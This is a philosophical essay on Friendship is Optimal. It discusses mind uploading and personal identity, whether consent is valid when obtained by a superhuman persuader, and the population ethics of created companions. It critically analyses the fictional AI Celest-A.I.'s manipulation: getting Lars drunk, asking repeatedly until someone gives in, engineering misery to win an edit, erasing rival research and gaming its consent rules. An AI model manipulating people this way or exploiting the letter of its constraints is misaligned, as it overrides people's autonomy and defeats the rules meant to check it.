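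The condition that nobody else is continuous with her led Parfit to doubt that identity is what we should care about. Suppose surgeons put each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, since they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so it seems that he no longer exists. But he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it is hard to believe that the success of both is as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters is being psychologically connected and continuous with someone in the future, whatever causes that relation, even if that someone isn't you.

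| Change | Biological view | Psychological view | Identity isn't what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pony's body | Ruth survives if the same organism stays alive throughout | Ruth survives | Ruth loses nothing that matters |
| A computer instead of a brain | Ruth dies | Ruth survives if the upload is conscious and there is only one | The upload gives Ruth what matters, even if it isn't her |
| An edited character | Ruth survives any edit | Ruth survives small edits, but perhaps not a huge one made all at once | Ruth loses more of what matters as the edit grows |

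Olson's biological view implies that Ruth dies when she uploads, but that a machine could give a living woman a stranger's whole character without killing her. On Shoemaker's psychological view, that change of character is a much greater threat to her survival. The hooves hardly threaten anyone's survival, provided that the machine reshapes a living body rather than replacing it.

Olson's view is also less bad for Ruth than it sounds. He accepts that most of us would care about whoever received our thinking brain as we care about ourselves, and he suggests that we may have this concern for whoever inherits our mind, even if they aren't us. Ruth could then believe that uploading will kill her and still have some reason to care about the pony's life as if it were her own.

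### Uploading at once or by degrees

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers describes three ways of moving a mind to a computer. In destructive uploading, technicians might freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. In gradual uploading, tiny machines would enter a living brain. Each would learn to imitate one neuron, replace it and move on to another, until a computer does all the brain's processing. Nondestructive uploading would copy a brain without harming it. Celest-A.I. destroys the body, so its method is destructive.

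None of this helps Ruth unless the upload is conscious. Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious, and if they are right, there is nobody in Equestria for whom life could go well or badly. Chalmers replies by imagining a gradual upload in which each new part does exactly what the old one did. He thinks it far more plausible that Ruth's consciousness would stay the same than that it would vanish or fade, and that a complete upload would therefore be conscious too. Replacing a single neuron seems too small a change to end her consciousness. If it faded instead, at some stage she could be seeing in black and white while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. The argument assumes that a computer can imitate everything neurons do. Someone who believes consciousness needs living tissue could also reject the argument by accepting that Ruth might be badly wrong about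 her own experience.

A conscious upload could still be somebody else. Suppose Celest-A.I. copies Ruth without harming her. She walks home, and a pony wakes up in Equestria remembering her life. Ruth seems to be the woman who walked home, and the pony seems to be a copy. But if the pony isn't Ruth while the woman is alive, it is hard to see why destroying the woman would turn the pony into Ruth. If Celest-A.I. waited a day before destroying her, she would probably spend that day terrified, and shortening the wait to a second doesn't obviously make her more likely to survive as the pony.

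One reply is that a person continues as whoever is most closely related to her, so the pony is Ruth only when the woman is gone. This makes Ruth's survival depend on what happens to someone else. Chalmers prefers to treat the case like Parfit's divided brain, so that Ruth survives as both, in the sense that matters. Many people would go further and say that both are literally Ruth. In a series of studies by Weaver and Turri, participants consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once. If that makes sense, the pony could be Ruth even while the woman was eating dinner at home. But if both were Ruth, they would be the same person as each other, which is hard to accept because they would soon have different experiences.

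The opposing argument starts from gradual uploading. Suppose Celest-A.I. replaces 1 per cent of Ruth's brain each month. After one month she is surely still Ruth, and no later month changes more than the first did. If she survives each step, she survives all hundred, and by then no brain is left. Chalmers then speeds the process up. It is hard to see why Ruth should survive if it takes years but die if it takes hours or seconds, or even if it happens all at once. An opponent can answer that the intermediate stages carry her identity from the brain to the computer. If a crew replaces a ship's planks one at a time, it is natural to say they still have the same ship, but if they burn it and build another from the plans, they arguably have a new one.

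Chalmers leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it, whereas he would happily upload gradually. Celest-A.I. could presumably offer the gradual method with little extra effort, and it should if it is unsure which theory of personal identity is true. Olson, however, would say that the organism still dies by the end.

Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 of them, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of identity and 17 per cent a biological one. Respondents also considered a teletransporter, which destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter; 38 per cent called this survival and 31 per cent death. Among those who held the psychological view, 67 per cent chose survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held the biological view. In the 2020 survey,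 about 27 per cent of philosophers called uploading survival and 54 per cent called it death. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) notes that those who expected to survive one procedure tended to expect to survive the other.

Psychologists have mostly asked the public whether uploading is right, rather than whether anyone survives it. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) gave 952 people in the United States and Finland a story in which tiny machines replace a scientist's neurons one by one. His body goes limp, and he wakes up elsewhere, usually inside a computer. Readers of science fiction approved more than others, and people who valued purity approved less. In one of the four studies, 160 visitors to a Finnish library each read one of four versions, in which his mind went into a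 computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Approval didn't differ measurably between versions, but about forty people per version is too few to rule out a modest effect.

The paper also reports that people who condemn suicide approve of uploading more, and it concludes that people don't see uploading as a kind of suicide. But it describes higher scores on its scale as meaning more acceptance of suicide, and if that is right, its figures show that people who condemn suicide approve of uploading less. The story is a poor test of the question in any case, because it tells everyone that the scientist wakes up.

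*Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 1,007 people, found that average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among people who didn't believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among the undecided and 3.91 among believers. Believers may think a person is a soul, which a copy of the brain could leave behind. They may also feel less need for a computer to live on in. The differences are small, and the study was exploratory, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

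### Small steps towards someone else

The argument from gradual uploading assumes that a tiny change can't make the difference between life and death. Parfit's combined spectrum shows where that assumption can lead. He imagines a long range of possible operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing to him. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, so the person who wakes up is a little less like Parfit and a little more like the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. Each operation further along the range replaces more cells. In the last, they destroy him and build a copy of Garbo out of new matter.

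Parfit survives the first operation and clearly doesn't survive the last. In between, either a few cells make the difference between his living and dying, or there are operations for which the question "Will that be me?" has no answer. He thinks a sharp line is very hard to believe in, because nothing about the cells could explain why it falls where it does. So he accepts that in the middle cases, once we knew exactly which cells and memories remained, there would be nothing more to find out. Someone who believes in souls can defend a sharp line, since a soul might either stay or leave, but couldn't tell which had happened.

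Each of Parfit's operations happens all at once, and he compares them as alternatives. In Equestria, one resident could go through a similar series of changes over a very long time. Suppose Celest-A.I. edits Marta once a century, always with her consent, and each edit preserves 99 per cent of her remaining links to the Marta who first arrived. After *n* edits, the share left is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37 per cent after 10,000 years, 20 per cent after about 16,000 and less than 0.01 per cent after 100,000.

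By then she may share no memory, friend or ambition with the woman who arrived. Yet at each stage she is strongly connected to who she was at the stage before, and on the psychological view this chain of connections means she is still Marta. Chalmers similarly thinks it reasonable to say that someone survives if a machine overhauls her mind one part at a time, with enough continuity at each stage. But if Celest-A.I. made all thousand edits in one night, the chain would break and, on the psychological view, Marta would be dead.

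It seems odd that the timetable could matter so much when the result is the same. One explanation is that the slow Marta has time to live with each change, question it and build the next part of her life on it. If identity isn't what matters, the difference between the timetables is smaller. Parfit thinks direct connections matter in themselves, and the first Marta has almost no direct connections to the last one on either timetable.

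Unedited people change a lot too. Most eighty-year-olds remember little of being six and want almost nothing they wanted then. Celest-A.I. could improve Marta's memory, and then she might be closer to her original self after ten thousand years than an ordinary old woman is to the child she was.

### The links people care about most

Treating every link as equally important simplifies the arithmetic, but few people think of themselves that way. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give them to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

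Many people share the nobleman's attitude. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after an accident. The participants rated whether he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or his memories of his life, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

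Another 209 people rated, from 0 to 100 per cent, how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. Moral traits averaged 60.7 per cent, other personality traits 51.8, desires and preferences 40.4, and memories 39.2. Losing enjoyment of a favourite food scored only 28.4, while losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69. By this measure, the edit that made Lars enjoy being a pony was probably fairly minor. Marta's edit would be much more serious if it took away her loyalty to her brother.

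Real illnesses show a similar pattern. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly the husbands and wives of patients, through online support groups. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient still seemed the same person underneath. The average was 4.22 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, 3.37 for Alzheimer's disease, and 2.99 for frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest or unfeeling. Moral change was by far the best predictor of whether patients seemed to have become someone else, and memory loss had no measurable effect once the analysis allowed for other symptoms. But the same relatives judged both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so their distress may have affected both answers.

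Moral improvement can also make someone seem like a different person. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does, whether people become better or worse. An optimiser that turned a cruel man into a saint might therefore seem to have replaced him, even to people delighted with the result.

But people may not mean "he isn't the same person" literally. Protzko (2023) points out that if the phrase is hyperbole, it shouldn't affect what people think the man still owes. A woman whose husband has become cruel through dementia may say that he is a stranger, but she doesn't usually think that her husband has died and she is free to remarry. These studies are better evidence about which parts of a person's character people most want to keep than about when someone stops existing.

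### A weaker stake in a distant life

If Marta's links to her future weaken by degrees, her reasons to care about that future for her own sake may weaken with them. Jeff McMahan develops this idea in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He distinguishes how good something is for a person's life as a whole from how much reason she has, at a particular time, to want it for her own sake. He calls the second her time-relative interest. In a simple version, a benefit worth *v* to a later self counts now as

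*v* × *c*

where *c* is the strength of the connection between the present and later selves, from 0 to 1. A later life worth 100 counts as 100 at full connection and as 20 at a connection of 0.2. If Marta could instead have an unedited life worth 30, with full connection, she would have more reason to want that one.

McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will kill her in five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more happy years, but she would lose all her memories and have a very different character and values. If every year is equally good, the treatment is better for her as she is now only if *c* is more than 5/60, or about 0.08. McMahan expects many of us to doubt that taking it would be wise, which suggests that we would feel very little connection to the person who existed afterward.

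The same sum limits how much a very long life can be worth to Marta. Suppose each year in Equestria is worth 1, and her connection to her future falls by 1 per cent a century. The first century counts as 100, the second as 99, the third as 98.01 and so on. However long she lives, the total never exceeds 100 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10,000. When she arrives, a hundred million happy years are worth no more to her than 10,000 years would be to someone who never changed. That is still far more than she could get on Earth, so slow change alone is a poor reason to refuse the offer.

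The discount measures the present Marta's stake in the later life, not how good that life is for the Marta who lives it. McMahan makes a similar point about injuries before birth. A foetus may have only a weak interest in its distant future, but the adult who grows up with the injury will have a strong interest in not having been injured. Celest-A.I. therefore couldn't excuse making later residents miserable by saying that the people who uploaded were barely connected to them.

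McMahan thinks that we survive only while enough of our own brain remains able to produce consciousness. On his view, a destructive upload ends Ruth's life, so the discount does not apply. Someone who follows Parfit could apply the discount to uploads too, and would conclude that Ruth has a large stake in her first centuries as a pony.

### Happy residents and dead applicants

If the biological view is right, everyone who walked into an upload centre died there, and the residents of Equestria are different people, who may be as happy as they say. The terminally ill lost a few weeks or months of life, while Rachel, the runaway, may have lost seventy years. None of the applicants got the life they agreed to, although each was replaced by a resident who remembers agreeing to it.

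Ruth can't settle the matter by saying she is still herself, because a perfect copy would say the same. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who have uploaded gradually and seem unchanged, most will come to believe that people survive uploading. He may be right, but they would come to believe this even if it were false.

Ruth might still reasonably take the risk. If she has forty good years left on Earth, and Equestria would be worth 10,000 such years to her if she survived, then even a 1 in 200 chance of surviving gives Equestria the higher expected value, at 50 years. Many people would refuse such odds, but someone who is dying or desperate has less to lose.

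Uploading is a different kind of gamble when nearly everybody does it. If a billion people each have an operation with a one-in-three risk of death, about 667 million will probably live. But people who upload are all betting on the same theory of identity, so if there is a one-in-three chance that the theory is false, there is a one-in-three chance that all one billion die. In that case, the ponies who remember being them would still urge their friends on Earth to follow.

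## Does agreement count when a far better persuader obtains it?

People may risk their lives on an uncertain theory of identity if they agree to, even when the risk is foolish. Everyone who uploads in *Friendship is Optimal* has agreed, and the TV Tropes summary calls the arrangement "completely consensual". But Celest-A.I. is far better at persuading people than they are at resisting, and it controls many of the circumstances in which they decide. This is a problem for anti-paternalists who approve of Equestria because people choose it, since their argument depends on the choices being people's own.

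### What counts as saying yes

The machine needs only spoken or written consent, which counts however little the person understands and whatever state he is in. The ban on coercion is just as narrow. When Lars objects that arranging events until people agree amounts to forcing them, the machine replies that it isn't coercion by the definition in its program. A change to a resident's mind also requires that the person want it "at their fundamental level", but the machine decides what is fundamental.

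Lars's agreement shows how little the rule requires. At one of the centres where people visit Equestria, he drinks a single virtual beer and gets drunk. According to the entry for *Friendship is Optimal*, the story hints that the machine put a large dose of alcohol straight into his blood to make him easier to manipulate. The entry adds that most legal and ethical systems wouldn't recognise the agreement he then gave as consent.

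The machine can also ask as often as it likes, and a single yes is permanent. TV Tropes points out that anyone who keeps refusing can never slip up, because a yes spoken in anger or frustration counts. If the machine asks once a day and each request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of holding out for ten years is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 2.6 per cent.

Even so, one man refuses until he dies. The machine could easily have taken him by force, so the rule was valuable to him. It let him keep his body and mind, though it didn't give him neighbours, a doctor or any peace. Nobody owed him their company, so he would have no complaint against the others if they had all left after thinking it over. But he does have a complaint against the machine if it emptied the world by getting agreement from people who were drunk, desperate or misinformed. His refusal also protected only himself,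 since the machine began taking the planet apart soon after he died.

### Information, competence and voluntariness

In medical ethics, valid consent requires more than saying yes. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Faden and Beauchamp hold that a patient authorises a treatment only if she acts intentionally, understands what she is agreeing to, and is free from other people's control. She must also be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the relevant facts.

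Ruth needs only the facts about uploading that could reasonably change her mind. These include the destruction of her body, the dispute over whether she would survive, the changes to her tastes, and what the machine intends to do with the Earth. The last matters because she hopes there will always be human beings there. She also has nobody else to ask. A patient who distrusts her surgeon can see another one, whereas Celest-A.I. has deleted Hanna's research from every website it could find and talked many of the programmers who understood the research into emigrating. It did this to prevent a hostile rival, but it also removed the people best able to give Ruth a second opinion.

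Lars fails the test of competence because he was drunk. On Earth he might have confirmed or withdrawn his agreement the next morning, but nobody can withdraw from an upload. Rachel is a child, and an adult or a court would normally decide for her. The best argument for letting her go is that Equestria is better for her than an abusive mother, and that argument doesn't depend on her agreement. David is lonely and unhappy, but he is an adult who can think. A rule that disqualified unhappy people would exclude many of the people with the most to gain.

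Voluntariness is harder to judge. Having no good alternative to uploading doesn't invalidate a dying woman's consent, just as it wouldn't if she were agreeing to a risky operation. In *Coercion* (1969), Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing what happens with what would normally have happened. A threat makes refusal worse than that baseline, while an offer adds an option and leaves refusal as it was. The dying woman gets an offer. For Lars, the answer depends on the baseline. Equestria was an offer compared with the half-empty Earth of the day he agreed, but Celest-A.I. had made refusing much worse than it would have been if the machine had never existed.

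### Choosing a life you can't imagine

Even a sober adult who had all the facts wouldn't know what it is like to be a pony. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this kind of ignorance prevents people from making some major choices rationally in the ordinary way. She imagines that you can become a vampire with one painless bite. You would be strong, elegant and immortal, but you would have to drink blood and avoid the sun. All your friends have done it and love it, and they tell you that you can't understand what it's like until you become one.

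Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, as tasting a durian does. It is personally transformative if it also changes what you care about. Becoming a vampire would be both. On the usual account, you choose rationally by estimating how good each outcome would be for you and how likely it is. But much of the value of a vampire's life lies in what it is like to live it, and you have no idea what that is. You also can't assume that your present preferences are the right ones to judge it by. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become, regardless of whether you would enjoy it.

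Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that we can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. Other people's reports help, as do similar experiences of our own. Pettigrew similarly argues in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that you can treat the value of the new life as one more thing you are uncertain about. Suppose Ruth thinks pony life will turn out to be worth either 22 or −50 to her, while life on Earth is worth 4. If *p* is her probability that it will be worth 22, she should upload, on this method, when

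22*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 4

which requires *p* to be more than 0.75. She can form a view about *p* from what earlier uploaders report. Paul objects that anyone who decides like this is letting statistics about strangers replace her own point of view. That seems a reasonable price for avoiding a terrible mistake. But since the machine has altered the uploaders, their reports should move *p* much less than those of ordinary parents or emigrants would.

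In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard doubts that people usually make such leaps. Someone who comes to love classical music goes to concerts, half understands them, and works at hearing more, so she acquires the new value gradually and partly through her own efforts. David went through something similar, because he played the game and had a romance with a pony called Butterscotch before he uploaded. He could learn from the game what the place and the company were like, but not what it is like to have a pony's tastes.

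Paul's argument makes Ruth's decision harder but doesn't invalidate her consent. A patient can consent to losing a leg although she has never lived with one leg. Her surgeon owes her an honest description and, if possible, a conversation with someone who has had the operation. Celest-A.I. could give Ruth the description, but it would struggle to find her an independent witness.

### Gratitude that anyone could have predicted

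A persuader can tell Ruth truthfully that she will be glad she uploaded. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when a prediction like this is a good reason to act. It often is, as when someone stays in to work on a paper instead of going to the cinema because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. But a fourteen-year-old could reason the same way about having a baby now, and she should wait even though she would love the child and be glad to have him.

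Harman argues that the girl, once she is a mother, can know that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the world that has her son in it. Her love for him gives her a reason for this preference, rather than clouding her judgement. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason. Harman therefore rejects the principle that if you can foresee reasonably preferring something later, you should prefer it now.

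In the cinema case, her gladness is good evidence that working was the better choice, because that is why she is glad. Harman notes that later gladness can lack this connection. It may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, or it may come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman's simplest example is a drug that makes you choose things that seriously harm you, while you remain delighted that you took it.

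Most of these apply in Equestria. When David uploaded, the machine turned Butterscotch from a game character into a conscious being, so David can't wish he had stayed on Earth, just as the young mother can't wish she had waited. After a century, Ruth may be unable to identify with the human woman she once was. Residents who don't know what happened to the Earth are glad because they have misleading evidence, and Lars is glad because his mind was edited. Uploading may still have been a good choice for all of them, but they would have been grateful even if it wasn't, so their gratitude is weak evidence that it was.

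Stronger gratitude wouldn't show that a choice was right either. Harman describes Mary, who is just managing with a career and four children and knows that a fifth would leave all of them worse off. If she stops at four, she will be mildly glad, but if she has a fifth, she will love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. She would be much gladder to have had the fifth child, even though she shouldn't have it.

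Harman acknowledges that a desire-satisfaction theorist would disagree, since on that theory a choice can be right because it leads to satisfied desires. But a choice can be good for someone who never consented to it. If a surgeon removes a mole from a patient who is asleep for a knee operation, she may wake up pleased and still say that he had no right to do it, and forgiving him would not change the fact that he removed it without asking.

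### Persuasion and manipulation

Iceman supposes that a machine could out-persuade everyone. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested whether machines can persuade better than humans. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems beat the debaters by another 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. After extra coaching, debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. In the fourth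 experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. An AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

The requests in these experiments were small, and none involved giving up a body. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments make it plausible that a machine could out-argue the best human advocates, but that is a much weaker claim than the one on TV Tropes, that Celest-A.I. could get almost anyone to upload.

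Being persuasive isn't wrong in itself. A brilliant doctor who convinces a frightened man to have his appendix out has done him a favour. The worry is that Celest-A.I. manipulates people, and philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a man, Irving, who wants Tonya to do something. He might nag her, make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his, or play up something she fears. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, but it isn't obvious what they have in common.

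A salesman who knows his customer is careful can manipulate her by showing her only the favourable test results and relying on her to reason from them. On one account, influence is manipulative when it bypasses a person's reason, so that she acts without weighing the considerations for herself. That account covers subliminal advertising but not the salesman.

The rival account, as *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains it, says that a manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that is mistaken by the manipulator's own standards. Robert Noggle defended a version of it in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). The salesman manipulates his customer because he expects the customer to end up with too high an opinion of the product. A missionary who frightens people with a hell he believes in isn't manipulating them, because he thinks their fear is appropriate. *Interpersonal Manipulation*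 grants that this account handles many standard cases and avoids counterexamples that defeated its competitors, but still rejects it.

| What the machine does | Does it bypass reason? | Does it induce error? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a dying woman truthfully that uploading would end her illness | No | No |
| Says nothing about its plans for the Earth | No, people reason from what they know | Yes, if it expects them to assume the Earth is safe |
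| Tells lonely David that attractive women chase "bad boys" | Partly, if despair takes over | Yes, if it thinks the picture is too bleak |
| Gets Lars drunk | Yes | Only if it thinks his drunken judgement is mistaken |
| Lets Lars spend a terrible month as an unedited pony | No, misery is a reason to want a change | No, he is right that he is miserable |
| Asks again every day for years | Yes, if people give in from exhaustion | No, unless they come to believe something false |

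The error account is surprisingly lenient toward Celest-A.I. because it depends on what the machine itself considers a mistake. The machine thinks uploading will satisfy Lars's values. If it gets him drunk to make him want what it thinks he ought to want, it may not be inducing an error by its own standards. The bypassing account gives a better answer, since the beer works by stopping Lars from thinking clearly.

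Neither account gives a reason to object to the terrible month, although many readers will think it one of the worst things the machine does. The machine gave Lars an excellent reason to ask for the edit by arranging for him to be miserable. Similarly, a plumber might secretly crack a pipe and then offer to mend it. The householder isn't confused about the leak and would be foolish to refuse the repair, but her agreement doesn't entitle the plumber to his fee, because he wronged her by creating the need. The objection to what the machine does is about voluntariness, and it would remain even if everything the machine told Lars were true.

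A useful test is whether someone would still have agreed if an honest adviser with no stake had described the offer while she was sober and under no pressure that the machine had created. The dying woman probably would have. If so, the machine's persuasiveness doesn't make her agreement less valid. By his own account, Lars would have refused the edit. The *Friendship is Optimal* post on the Eldraeverse forum calls for "rather tighter consent rules" without spelling them out. Such rules could include independent advice, a waiting period and a limit on repeated requests. A machine bound only by their exact wording might still get round them, for example by using a compulsory month of reflection to persuade the applicant's friends.

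### Living at the mercy of a kind machine

Even if the machine honoured the spirit of all these rules, Ruth would still live in a country where it controls the ground under her feet and can rearrange nearly everything except her mind without asking. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that this kind of power makes people unfree even if nobody uses it. A slave whose gentle master never interferes is still a slave, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in your choices without being answerable to you. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who can do almost anything she wants, but only because her doting husband, Torvald, lets her. Residents of Equestria similarly need the machine's permission even to die.

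In *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), Matthew Kramer objected to Pettit's view with the example of a gentle giant who could enslave a village but prefers to live alone in a cave. Pettit's definition seems to make the villagers unfree, although the giant is very unlikely to trouble them. Unlike the giant, Celest-A.I. arranges the residents' lives every day, and they can't make it stop. This is true even though its program gives it a fixed purpose, which might make it seem safer than Torvald, who could always change his mind. Its rule against editing minds without consent does limit its power, but the residents didn't write that rule and couldn't strengthen it.

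A defender of Equestria can reply that freedom matters only as far as people want it. If Ruth prefers not to live at anyone's mercy, even a kind machine leaves that preference unmet. A strong enough preference of this kind could make Earth the better place for her, as her hope for humanity could. On this view, if she doesn't care who is in charge, she loses nothing by living under the machine.

Isaiah Berlin, in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), pointed out that if freedom were the absence of frustrated desires, a slave could become free by training himself not to want what his master denies him. The defender avoids this absurdity by admitting that contented residents are unfree but denying that this harms them. The defender must then say the same of Nora if she agreed to take a pill from Torvald that stopped her from minding her lack of freedom. Anyone who thinks she would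 still be missing something good believes that freedom is good for her whether or not she wants it, which is an objective-list view of well-being.

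## Do satisfied people made to order add value, and what of those left outside?

Celest-A.I. asks every human for consent before uploading them, but never asks the made-to-order companions or the aliens. It can't ask the companions for consent before they exist. It could ask the aliens before taking their planets apart, but its rules protect only those who fit its definition of "human". Companions make up most of a typical shard's population, so they probably outnumber the former humans, and Celest-A.I. destroys whole alien civilisations. Whether Equestria is good overall may therefore depend more on these two groups than on Ruth, David and Lars.

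### Adding companions to the sum

Suppose 100 uploaded people each have a life worth 80, on a scale where lives above 0 are worth living and lives below 0 are not. The machine then creates 900 companions, each with a life worth 60. To isolate the value of the companions' own lives, assume their company doesn't change how well the uploaded people live.

On the total view, one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. The 100 uploaded people have a welfare of 80 each, or 8,000 in total, and the 900 companions have 60 each, which adds 54,000 and brings the total to 62,000. On this view, creating the companions is by far the best thing the machine has done. On the average view, one population is better than another if its average welfare is higher. Creating the companions lowers the average from 80 to 62, so it makes things worse, even though nobody loses anything and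 900 people have good lives.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defended a critical-level view, on which a new life improves the world only if it is better than a fixed level above 0. If that level is 50, each uploaded person counts for 30 and each companion for 10, and the score rises from 3,000 to 12,000. Adding a companion whose life is worth 40 would lower the score by 10, even though she would be glad to be alive.

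On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The uploaded people gain nothing here, and if the machine hadn't made the companions, nobody would have missed out. Jan Narveson summed up this attitude in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

| View | Uploaded people only | With the companions | Verdict on adding them |
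|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 | 62,000 | Better |
| Average | 80 | 62 | Worse |
| Critical level of 50 | 3,000 | 12,000 | Better |
| Person-affecting | | Nobody gains or loses | No gain |

All four views have implications that most people find hard to accept. On the total view, 60,000 companions with lives worth 1 would be better than 900 with lives worth 60, which leads to Parfit's enormous population living on muzak and potatoes. On the average view, adding one tortured person with a life worth −100 would be better than adding the 900 happy companions, because the average would fall only to about 78. On the critical-level view, adding one tortured person would also be better than adding twenty people with lives worth 40, because it would lower the score by 150 rather than 200. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

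In *Weighing Lives* (2004), John Broome identifies a problem for neutrality. Suppose the machine could give the same companion a life worth 60 or 30. If creating her is neutral, and "neutral" means equally good, then a world with her in it is as good as one without her, whichever life she gets. The two worlds with her in them must then be equally good, but the one where her life is worth 60 is plainly better for her. Someone who believes in neutrality can say that the worlds with and without her aren't comparable, rather than equally good. It then becomes difficult to say how many such additions could make up for a definite loss to somebody else.

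### Kate and the red tree

The philosopher Fehige (1998) argues in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* that we do no good by creating a preference and then satisfying it. He imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Kate now has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to believe that we have done her any good. If Fehige is right, a desire theorist should not expect the companions to be valuable just because each comes with thousands of preferences, nearly all of them met.

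Fehige concludes that having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, which he calls antifrustrationism, only unmet preferences affect how good a world is, and they make it worse. A companion whose satisfied preferences have a total strength of 60 and whose unmet ones have a strength of 2 would count as −2, not 58. Nine hundred of them would make the world worse by 1,800. If Celest-A.I. made companions whose every preference was met, they would count as 0, the same as if it hadn't made them.

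An antifrustrationist could still want the companions for the sake of the uploaded people. If each of the 100 has an unmet preference for company, with a strength of 30, the companions remove 3,000 points of frustration and add 1,800, a net improvement of 1,200. But editing out the loneliness and creating nobody would be better still.

The case of Kate is a strong argument against just counting satisfied preferences, but a weaker one for the view that creating happy people is pointless. Kate needn't see the tree, enjoy it or even know that it is red. A companion who wakes up looking forward to the day has something Kate doesn't get from the pill. Hedonists can therefore agree with Fehige about Kate and still think a companion's life adds value. So can desire theorists who, like Bykvist, count a satisfied preference only if the person is glad about it.

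Antifrustrationism also implies that an empty universe is better than any version of Equestria in which somebody has even one unmet preference. On this view, if David had a magnificent life of a hundred million years but always slightly regretted failing his first magic exam, then as far as his preferences go, it would have been better if he had never existed.

Peter Singer once held a similar view and gave it up. In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books* in 1980, he compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a "moral ledger". Satisfying the preference cancels the debit but leaves no profit. In the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), he worried that this view would make it wrong to have a very happy child who would have a few unmet preferences. He also compared a universe without sentient life to one full of people who love each other, raise children and seek knowledge.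 If the peopled universe is better, as most of us think, something besides avoiding frustration must be good. By the time he wrote *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, he had become a hedonist. He would then have counted the happy companions' pleasure as fully as David's, although his 1980 view implied that they add nothing to the world.

### How other people judge additions

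Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, put questions like these to 5,776 people in nine experiments. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral. They rated how adding one person would change that world, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (no difference) to 7 (much better). The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. Participants therefore thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy one was bad.

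Another 369 people gave similar answers when the world was either empty or already contained ten billion neutral people. Adding a happy person scored 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the full one, while adding an unhappy person scored 2.38 and 3.14. These averages are evidence that most people don't hold either neutrality or the asymmetry, a view often paired with it that says creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people isn't good.

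The happy newcomers in these experiments were much better off than everybody else, whereas Equestria's companions, in the example above, are worse off than the people they join. In a later experiment that comes closer to Equestria's case, 482 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 with one that also contained another 1,000 people, who lived too far away for the two groups ever to meet. Scores below 4 favour the smaller civilisation.

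| Happiness of the extra 1,000 people | Answering by gut feeling | Answering after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |
| 50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| 90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |

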